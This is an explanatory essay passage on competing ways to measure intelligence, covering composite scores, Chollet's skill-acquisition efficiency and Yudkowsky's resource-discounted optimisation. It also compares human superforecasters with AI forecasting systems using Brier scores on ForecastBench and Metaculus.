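3. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and there is no uniquely correct way to sort them into types or to decide how much each type should count.
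4. Any single score therefore depends on arbitrary choices. One model might rate a system's intelligence at 3.56, while an equally plausible model gives a very different result.
5. Where success at different goals is only weakly correlated, a single score also discards a huge amount of information.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would regard Legg and Hutter's total as one more composite among many, although it starts from nearly the same definition of intelligence as their own. They also don't think human abilities provide a natural standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so their abilities could be used instead. Humans learn language easily and struggle with abstract logic, and a test built around humans will tend to give the most weight to what humans find easy.

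The New Atlantis quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who says nobody has evidence for a correct ranking of a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. The magazine adds that dogs respond to human tones of voice and gestures in ways that chimpanzees cannot, but cannot use tools as crows do. A dog would therefore rank above a crow at getting on with people but below it at getting food out of a crevice.

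The argument still allows some comparisons. An agent that does better than another at every goal ranks higher whatever weight each goal gets. Arbitrary choices also matter little when scores on different goals rise and fall together. Similarly, statisticians have to choose which goods to include in a measure of inflation, but if nearly all prices double, any sensible selection will show about the same rise. The argument is therefore strong for agents with very uneven abilities. For people, its strength depends on how closely their scores on different goals correlate.

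### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it resembles ours and *strange* to the degree that it differs. An agent is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do, and inwardly familiar if it also works by the same mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. They consider AI the strangest intelligence yet, because it has a different architecture and did not evolve to survive in the natural world.

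A strange intelligence may combine superhuman performance at some tasks with surprising failures at others. Schneider calls such AI systems *savant systems* and warns that people who don't expect superintelligence until AI behaves just like a human could be caught off guard.

Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by altering it in ways people don't notice. Some critics concluded that the programs had never learned the concepts, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the data that humans cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which people don't treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

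This affects what a tester can infer from success at one of the four goals. If a person solves unfamiliar puzzles well, a tester can guess that they will also do well at other mental tests, because those abilities tend to go together in humans. The tester has no such pattern to rely on for an unfamiliar kind of agent. A language model's high IQ score or a single absurd mistake is therefore only weak evidence about whether it can forecast elections or write a good song.

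### Whether human intelligence is itself specialised

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that not even humans have general intelligence. They say evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and left them poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that run on ordinary computers now play far better. In their view, people feel general only because they cannot perceive the gaps in their own abilities.

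Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims could be true, because the first is about an idealised brain without those limits.

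Humans can forecast, solve puzzles, write songs and persuade people, even if human intelligence covers only a small part of all possible tasks. People's inability to echolocate, for example, therefore doesn't show that they use different abilities to write songs and to win arguments. Goldfeder and colleagues make a more relevant point, which is that tasks can compete for an agent's limited resources. They expect a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry to be worse at predicting protein structures than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts of its own.

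They propose aiming for *superhuman adaptable intelligence* instead of generality. An AI with this kind of intelligence could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly an agent learns new skills. That seems like a single quantity again, but they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so someone would still have to choose which skills to time.

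Stuart Armstrong gave a numerical example of how specialists might be more powerful than generalists in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong. He scored hypothetical agents from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, and defined an agent's power as the product of the three scores. Suppose that agents with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised agent is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises any weakness. Armstrong also supposed that specialists might combine badly. If joining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) gave only (21, 21, 5), the combination would have a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone.

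Armstrong made these numbers up to show what a lack of general intelligence could look like, but he still believed that general intelligence was possible. One commenter objected that humans have learned to specialise in fields such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution never produced specialists. That suggests a general ability to learn is a good route to specialised skill. Armstrong attributed much of this to the knowledge that societies build up. Another commenter thought the nearest thing to a module for general intelligence might be a module for acquiring skills, which would produce more specialised modules as needed.

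Some of Armstrong's evidence is out of date. He pointed to programs that could play chess or *Jeopardy!* but do little else, whereas Schneider regards modern chatbots as general intelligences, though with serious gaps.

### Why test scores correlate

Scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and *g* summarises these correlations. The view that people have several separate abilities has to explain them, because if the abilities are separate, a person's score on one test should be a poor guide to their score on another. Armstrong points out that the correlations don't show that humans are intelligent across all domains, but something must still cause them.

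Tests may correlate because they draw on some of the same abilities, even if no single ability contributes to every test. Suppose there are many unrelated abilities, all equally variable, and each test draws equally on four of them. Two tests that share two of their four abilities will have a correlation of 0.5. Davis and colleagues accept that most real activities draw on several intelligences. This explanation also fits Visser's musical and bodily tests, which may share few abilities with the test of general ability.

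Abilities could be correlated for other reasons. Good schooling and health could improve several abilities at once, and one ability could help another to develop, as when a child who reads well learns mathematics from books. Some readers of Armstrong's post compared *g* to a "sports quotient". A fit person will beat a very unfit one at most sports, so a single number for sporting ability would be useful for comparing ordinary people, but much less useful for choosing between an Olympic weightlifter and an Olympic marathon runner.

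Gardner leaves attention and motivation off his list of intelligences because they help with every kind of content. Defenders of a single quantity can reasonably reply that one might want *g* to mean a capacity that helps with everything. The disagreement is therefore partly about which capacities deserve to be called intelligence. It is also partly about the factual question of how much these shared capacities explain the differences in people's success at each goal.

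### The questions that divide the views

Whether the four measures reflect several abilities or a single quantity depends on three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

A score may reflect an agent's advantages, such as experience, as well as its ability. A manager's score for tacit knowledge, for example, may mostly reflect years in the job. Chollet's view starts from this problem. Until somebody separates the agent's own contribution from such advantages, a gap between a person's forecasting and persuasion scores is poor evidence that the person has two different abilities.

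Researchers could test the same people on all four goals to see whether their scores correlate. Strong correlations would make a single summary useful, though they could still arise because the goals draw on some of the same abilities, not because there is a single quantity. If the correlations were weak, a single summary would hide most of the differences that matter to anyone choosing a forecaster or a songwriter.

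Scores on different abilities can be correlated without sharing a unit. Taller people tend to be heavier, but nobody can say how many centimetres are worth a kilogram. Similarly, good forecasters might also tend to be good songwriters, but we still wouldn't know how much extra forecasting accuracy would make up for a worse song.

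## The view that success must be discounted for experience and resources

On the third view, a score at any goal is weak evidence of intelligence until someone adjusts it for what the agent was given and what it used up. A mediocre songwriter with a large budget can hire good musicians, and a dull speaker with an army can force people to obey. Their scores for songwriting and influencing people would partly reflect the budget and the army.

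### How agents can buy success

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues for this view by describing a program that barely adapts. It stores situations with a good action for each, and in a new situation it repeats the action stored for the most similar one. With enough storage, this program can master any task for which its builders can generate unlimited training data, such as a video game. More data will raise its score without making it better at situations unlike those it has stored. A high score on such a task therefore can't show that an agent adapts well.

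Developers can also program the solution to a task into a system. If an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ-test question and writes a program that applies the method, the program will get those questions right, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill with either unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge.

Chollet thinks skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that also work for other things. Deep Blue beat the world's best player in 1997 without those abilities, which many researchers in the 1970s had assumed a chess machine would need. Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the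 game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, non-champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Practice is harder to get when data are scarce. A forecaster cannot rerun an election a million times and tabulate the results, but can pay for private polls, just as a campaigner can pay for advertising. Something other than ability can raise the score at each of the four goals, though what it is varies. The argument for discounting success is weakest when people have similar training and means, because their advantages roughly cancel out.

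### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet proposes measuring *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much skill an agent gains relative to its prior knowledge and experience. If two agents start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

In his set-up, an agent first trains on a task, getting feedback on its responses. It then produces a fixed method, which the tester tries on new situations. Skill is the method's average score, and intelligence is a property of the agent that produced the method.

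The formula compares everything with the shortest method that performs well enough at the task. Chollet measures length as Legg and Hutter do, by the number of bits in the shortest program. The parts are:

- **Priors (P):** the share of that method that the agent's starting knowledge already supplies. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so knowing Latin adds almost nothing to the priors for forecasting fog.
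- **Experience (E):** the relevant information that is new to the agent at each step of training, added up and divided by the length of the method. If a fast learner absorbs everything in ten lessons and a slow learner needs 100, only ten count for the fast learner, even if both sit through all 100.
- **Generalisation difficulty (GD):** the share of the method that is still missing when one combines the agent's starting knowledge with the shortest rule that would have been perfect in training. It is zero if that rule also works afterwards.
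- **Scope:** the set of tasks over which the tester averages the results.

Generalisation means coping with situations that differ from those in training. Suppose a learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both examples but fails if −0.1 is also "true". Storing both examples and giving each new number the label of the nearest one would classify −0.1 correctly. This method takes more space to write down than the rule, but it handles unexpected cases better.

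The full formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. C is a possible course of training and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the courses after which the agent reaches θ, so an agent that often fails to learn the task gets less credit. Put simply, each task's contribution is skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by priors plus experience.

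Suppose Ana and Ben learn to forecast fog at an airport and end up equally accurate. The shortest adequate method is 1,000 bits long, and each starts with 200 of those bits. Ana absorbs the other 800 the first time she meets them. Ben needs so much repetition that his experience adds up to 1,800 bits. For both, the simplest rule that fits the training, combined with their starting knowledge, still leaves out half of the method. A third agent is a program with the whole method written in. The value of ω × θ is 1 for all three.

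| Agent | Accuracy | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Equal | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Ben | Equal | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Program | Equal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana scores twice as high as Ben because she needed half as much information in total. The program scores zero because it had nothing left to work out.

Even with this discount, testers must still decide how much each task should count. Chollet calls these values, ω, subjective, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring every agent on one absolute scale. He thinks a tester has to choose a scope, and that human tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess for now.

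### Dividing optimisation power by resources

Yudkowsky proposed a broader discount in *Optimization*, a 2008 blog post. He suggested measuring intelligence by dividing an agent's optimisation power, which is how unlikely it is that chance would do as well, by the resources used. An AI researcher had suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input, but Yudkowsky thought this treated resources as if they were results.

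Yudkowsky's main example is evolution. It has produced butterflies, which engineers could not build, but it needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a follow-up post, he claims that human engineers would far surpass biology if they had 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments. Nobody can test that claim, but it shows that he wants to compare results achieved with the same resources.

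Yudkowsky also used division by resources to answer a reader who asked what separates optimisation power from wealth and power. Suppose a billionaire and a clerk each get a bridge built in their home town, the billionaire by paying for it and the clerk through a clever campaign. If the two outcomes were equally unlikely to happen by chance, both people showed the same optimisation power, but the clerk used far fewer resources. Yudkowsky's other requirement, success in many domains, would not by itself separate intelligence from wealth, because money also helps in many domains.

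Dividing by resources can favour very simple agents, however. One reader imagined a program that has to output ten million identical bits. Only two sequences qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power, and a few lines of code can achieve it with almost no resources. Far more sequences of that length would make a pleasant song, so producing one counts as fewer bits, although it takes much more work. Dividing by resources then increases the simple program's advantage. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem seems easy because the reader's own mind had found the short program without apparent effort. His reply credits whoever thought of the program instead of the program itself, as Chollet credits the engineer.

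The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". He preferred a *production function*, which describes how the output on a task depends on each input. An economist could then estimate how much more an agent would achieve with, say, another hour or another computer.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this. If one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, both get the same number of bits per calculation, but he thought the second mind might be much better designed. An 80-bit outcome is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one. He called dividing optimisation by resources "handwaving" and accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which an observer could rank two agents if one did better with the same resources but could not rank many other pairs.

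### Whether the most powerful ruler is the most intelligent person

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes what happens when success is not discounted for experience and resources. Asked what intelligence was, he said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel agreed that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

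He considered defining intelligence instead as skill at working with abstract concepts and mentally rotating shapes. But the most powerful people aren't the best at these tasks, and he suggested, without giving figures, that this skill might correlate with extreme power even less than height does.

In *AI 169 New Knowledge*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that within the human range, other factors matter more to gaining power than being among the very most intelligent. If power is the sum of four equally important and unrelated traits, including intelligence, then someone with a level of power that only one person in 3.5 million matches would be expected to have a level of intelligence that about one in 160 matches. Intelligence could therefore be a cause of power even though the most powerful person is far from the most intelligent, and power is a poor measure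 of intelligence among the most powerful people.

Judging intelligence by efficiency provides a more direct reply to Patel's questioner. A president gives orders through a government that already exists, so he should be credited only with what he achieves beyond what others would have in the same office. But gaining the office may itself be an achievement. Someone who rose from obscurity to rule a country did something that an heir to a throne did not, and discounting all of the ruler's authority would erase that difference.

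Another reply is to compare agents across many starting positions. A reader of *Optimization* remarked that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could make little more than a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle, though he would be equally intelligent in both places. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* suggests that people usually gain power roughly in proportion to the power they already have. If so, someone who starts with ten times as much power as an equally able rival will still have ten times as much at the end, and the gap will not reflect a difference in ability.

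Legg and Hutter's formula already allows for this, because it treats an army as part of the environment and scores the agent across environments with and without one. Patel's objection therefore weakens judgments based on people's careers more than it weakens the formal definition. But nobody can run that comparison on a real person, for example by testing Stalin on a desert island. Games such as Go give everyone an equal start, but Patel thinks they mislead people about power because they leave out the authority and trust that power mostly depends on.

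Patel himself cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that people's IQs are only modestly correlated with their incomes, while national average IQs are strongly correlated with how well countries do. Patel thinks this is because intelligence also benefits other people, for example by making societies better at cooperating. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The national correlation is weak evidence for this explanation, since richer countries can afford the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores.

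Treating the group as the agent explains why a ruler can achieve so much without extraordinary intelligence, but it doesn't settle how much credit the ruler deserves. The line between an individual and a group could be less clear for AI. One reader of Patel's post argued that thousands of copies of one system could work together, combining a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people.

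### Which resources should count

Chollet's formula discounts only for information, so a president's authority or a campaigner's advertising budget would lower their scores only if it gave them relevant knowledge. Yudkowsky wants to discount for resources in general, which requires deciding what a resource is.

A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggested that something is a resource if it can serve several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. Money and time are resources by this definition. The main thing Chollet discounts for is knowledge, which mostly isn't, because a forecaster who uses a fact can use it again.

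Adding up different resources also requires exchange rates. Economists can use market prices, but Yudkowsky replied that this only leaves the valuation to the people who set the prices. Using market prices also makes it hard to judge how intelligent a whole economy is, because its resources would be valued at its own prices. Some inputs have no price or obvious unit. If Yudkowsky draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, nobody can say how much of a resource he has used.

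### Whether past learning is a cost

Somebody who has studied statistics will probably learn to forecast epidemics faster than somebody who hasn't. That training could count as an advantage to subtract when measuring intelligence, or as part of the person's ability to learn.

Chollet discounts for knowledge about the world but not for inborn learning strategies, which he regards as intelligence itself. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective, since the brain's navigation mechanisms, for example, could count as either. In the basic version of his measure, he also avoids the question of earlier study by resetting the agent before each new task, although he says the measure could be extended to agents that learn throughout their lives.

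It is also unclear how far back to count an agent's experience and resources. Yudkowsky considered another possible divisor, which *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises as the amount of optimisation already done on the agent. By that measure, billions of years of evolution count against even a newborn baby. Chollet instead uses the knowledge humans are born with as the baseline for everyone.

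As with help from contacts, whether to discount experience can depend on what the score is for. If the score is used to predict how well someone will forecast, discounting their knowledge of statistics would make the prediction worse, because that knowledge will help with many future forecasts. An advantage gained by memorising last year's exam answers should be discounted, since it will not help with this year's exam.

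### Whether anyone can calculate the discount

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly for real tasks. It depends on finding shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. For a task such as writing a good wedding song, nobody could write down an exact test of what counts as a solution, and there is no complete record of everything the songwriter has heard. Yudkowsky likewise writes in *Optimization* that exact measurement is impossible outside small, formal domains.

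Testers can instead try to give everyone the same advantages. Chollet recommends tests that assume only a stated set of basic knowledge about objects (that they persist and move as wholes), goals (that some things pursue them), small numbers and simple geometry. The tasks should not use language, learned symbols such as arrows, or anything people may have practised, such as chess. He built ARC, a set of puzzles, on these principles. He thinks a machine with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it, and that one with less is at a disadvantage.

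Giving people the same advantages removes the need to estimate how much each advantage helped, but it requires control over the conditions. An employer can give two new salespeople similar customers and the same training, then see who sells more. Without such control, an observer may know whether to raise or lower a score but not by how much. If a campaigner wins over a town with $1,000 after a rival failed there with $1 million, how much more intelligent this shows her to be depends on what else each of them had, including the townspeople's trust.

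## Forecasting, measured by accuracy

Forecasting tournaments provide much of the control that such comparisons need. Everyone answers the same questions by the same deadline, most of the useful information is public, and events determine the correct answers.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

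The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but says q. The score she should expect is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from her uncertainty about the weather, and she can't change it by stating a different number. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for stating a probability she doesn't believe. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for hedging at 50%, and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

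The *logarithmic score* that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss is also proper, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1 for that question, whereas the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The two rules can therefore rank forecasters differently. Suppose nine out of ten events happen, and one forecaster said 99% every time while another said 75%. The first has the better Brier score, 0.098 against 0.113, but the second has the lower average logarithmic penalty, 0.40 against 0.47 using natural logarithms. Which rule to use depends on how much damage a confident mistake would do.

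Some studies use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, because it adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, including "no". *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, is one example. On this scale, a 75% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.125 instead of 0.0625. For yes-or-no questions, halving the score converts it to the 0-to-1 scale.

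### Calibration and discrimination

A good Brier score depends on two skills. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't.

Suppose seven out of ten events happen. Clara gives each event a 70% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. David gives a 90% chance to six events, all of which happen, and a 40% chance to the other four, one of which happens. His score is (6 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.09. David is slightly miscalibrated, but he scores much better than Clara because he could tell which events were more likely.

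The Brier score splits exactly into these parts:

| Part of the score | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the events | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Minus discrimination | 0 | 0.135 |
| Plus miscalibration | 0 | 0.015 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3, because 70% of the events happened. David's discrimination measures how far the frequencies in his two groups, 100% and 25%, are from that overall 70%: 0.6 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.7)² = 0.135. His miscalibration measures how far the same frequencies are from the probabilities he gave, 90% and 40%: 0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.4)² = 0.015.

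Miscalibration is much easier to correct than poor discrimination. If David's pattern held over hundreds of questions (ten are far too few to establish it), anyone could read his 90% as nearly 100% and his 40% as 25%, and his score would improve to about 0.075. No such correction would help Clara, because her forecasts don't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured both skills in a tournament for political experts from 1987 to 2003. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that many of the experts did worse than chance, and all of them did worse than simple algorithms, such as extrapolating recent trends.

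### The IARPA tournaments

After those results, it was unclear whether anyone could be consistently good at political forecasting. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tested this in a series of tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%, so nobody could get a good score just by predicting near-certain outcomes.

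The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events in the first two years. They all had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of tests to enter, and they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The results may therefore not apply to people in general.

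In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to one of three training conditions and one of three working arrangements. Volunteers received training in probabilistic reasoning, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. They worked alone, worked alone but saw what others believed, or worked in online teams of about 15. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups probably came from the training and the teams, not from who was in each group.

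The training took about an hour to read. The module on probabilistic reasoning taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for biases such as wishful thinking. Kokotajlo reports that trained forecasters were more accurate in all four years. They also made more forecasts per question, which could explain some of the improvement, but the training also seems to have helped directly. Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, which Kokotajlo takes to mean that their Brier scores were 23% lower. Team members shared news articles and argued about each other's reasoning.

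Skill was fairly stable: the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, whereas luck alone would have produced a correlation of about zero. Each year, the project called the top 2% *superforecasters*, and about 70% of them kept that status the following year. But it also put superforecasters together in teams, so working with other good forecasters may explain part of their continued success. Doug Lorch, the best superforecaster in the second year, scored 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 2, when random guessing would have scored 0.53. Someone who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time would score about 0.13.

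Some forecasters may have stayed accurate from year to year because they worked harder every year, rather than because they had more ability. Mellers and colleagues found that the best forecasters did better on tests of reasoning, but also spent longer deliberating and updated their forecasts more often.

The project's official forecasts combined many people's probabilities and pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. When several people have different evidence for the same conclusion, their combined evidence usually justifies more confidence than any of them has alone. In a *prediction market*, people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The project did 25% to 30% better than a prediction market whose traders were intelligence analysts with access to classified information. This is good evidence that accuracy depends on more than access to information. However, a large group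 and its method of combining forecasts produced this result, not any single forecaster.

### AI forecasters against human experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction platforms and are often about one-off events.

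When the Forecasting Research Institute published *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, and the best AI model had 0.101. By spring 2026 the gap was 0.017. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend and projected that LLMs would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

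The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, and combines forecasts from several language models. Another model then analyses the reasoning and produces the final forecast. The institute's statistical test gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a difference at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. This is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it, because a small set of questions might not reveal a real difference.

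The comparison also relies on old human forecasts. Superforecasters last took part in July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, notes that 39 of them forecast once and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved. The newest AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although the Good Judgment Project had shown that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to doubt the AI results, but the objection is fair. The institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

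More recent human results come from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. It is open to people and AI systems and rewards forecasts that stay close to the truth for longest. In spring 2026 the best AI came third, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months. The scoring rule may also favour programs, which can update constantly without getting tired.

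Metaculus also runs FutureEval, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or "bots", on the same questions. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability divided by the professionals' probability for what actually happened. If the bots say 60%, the professionals say 66%, and the event happens, the bots score −9.5. These are the averages that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports:

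| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A larger team did not help the bots, as all 274 together scored −12.08.

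Together, the results from ForecastBench and Metaculus are good evidence that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as expert humans on questions that resolve within a few months, but weaker evidence that AI is better. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still do better over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

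AI systems are also much cheaper to use. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week's work, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Developers can also give a system only the data available at some past date, see how well it would have forecast what followed, improve it and run it again. People can't practise this way on outcomes they already know. On the view that success must be discounted for the resources used, an AI should get credit for its low running cost but have its accuracy discounted for the extra practice.

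### Choosing the questions

Brier scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. If it rains in a desert on one day in a hundred, anyone who forecasts a 1% chance of rain every day will score about 0.01. But if events are as unpredictable as coin tosses, even the best forecaster should expect to score 0.25. People who can choose their own questions can therefore improve their scores by choosing easy ones.

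Comparing forecasters on identical questions solves this, but ForecastBench can't do it when people and AI systems forecast in different years. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the prediction market's error and subtracts that error from the forecaster's Brier score. It then converts the result into an index on which higher is better and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. As Dominus points out, this index can change for reasons unrelated to the forecaster. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the pool of questions had become harder.

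Even a fair adjustment for difficulty wouldn't show whether the questions were worth asking. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can largely answer these from sports and climate databases, whereas Good Judgment says its clients ask about unprecedented situations with little data. Forecasters who were accurate on some IARPA questions tended to be accurate on others, so forecasting skill carries over to some extent. But nearly all of those questions were about geopolitics in the near future.

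### Small samples and slow answers

Luck has a large effect on a forecaster's score when she has answered few questions. Suppose she gives every event a 70% chance, and 70% is the true chance each time. Her expected Brier score is 0.21, but her actual score will typically differ from that by about 0.06 over ten independent questions and by about 0.02 over 100. ForecastBench found a gap of about 0.02 between AI and superforecasters. When two people answer the same questions, some of this luck cancels out because the same surprises hurt both of their scores.

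For example, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 races. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130, so this single race could change either score by more than the 0.015 gap between the first two.

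The superforecasters and Polymarket favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. He won, but if he had lost, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats in Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, all of whom won, so a single good guess about the national mood could have helped the superforecasters in all four states.

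Early leads can disappear as more results come in. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By April, only one was still ahead, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026).

Luck matters even more when observers pick out the best of many forecasters. One developer behind the AI company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in the market's history, but when many people bet, some will do extremely well by chance. Preseen did not finish in the top five of the summer Metaculus Cup.

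More questions would reduce the effect of luck, but they are hard to get for events far in the future. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten's author asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, which nobody can check for years. Testers can score short-term forecasts instead and hope that the skill carries over to long-term ones, but Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict after five or ten.

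### Forecasts that change the outcome

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect what happens. Suppose an influential analyst thinks a bank has a 50% chance of failing. If she says so and nobody reacts, her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she instead says 99%, and this causes a panic that makes failure 99% likely, her expected score is about 0.01. Lower Brier scores are better, so the rule rewards her for exaggerating the risk and causing the panic.

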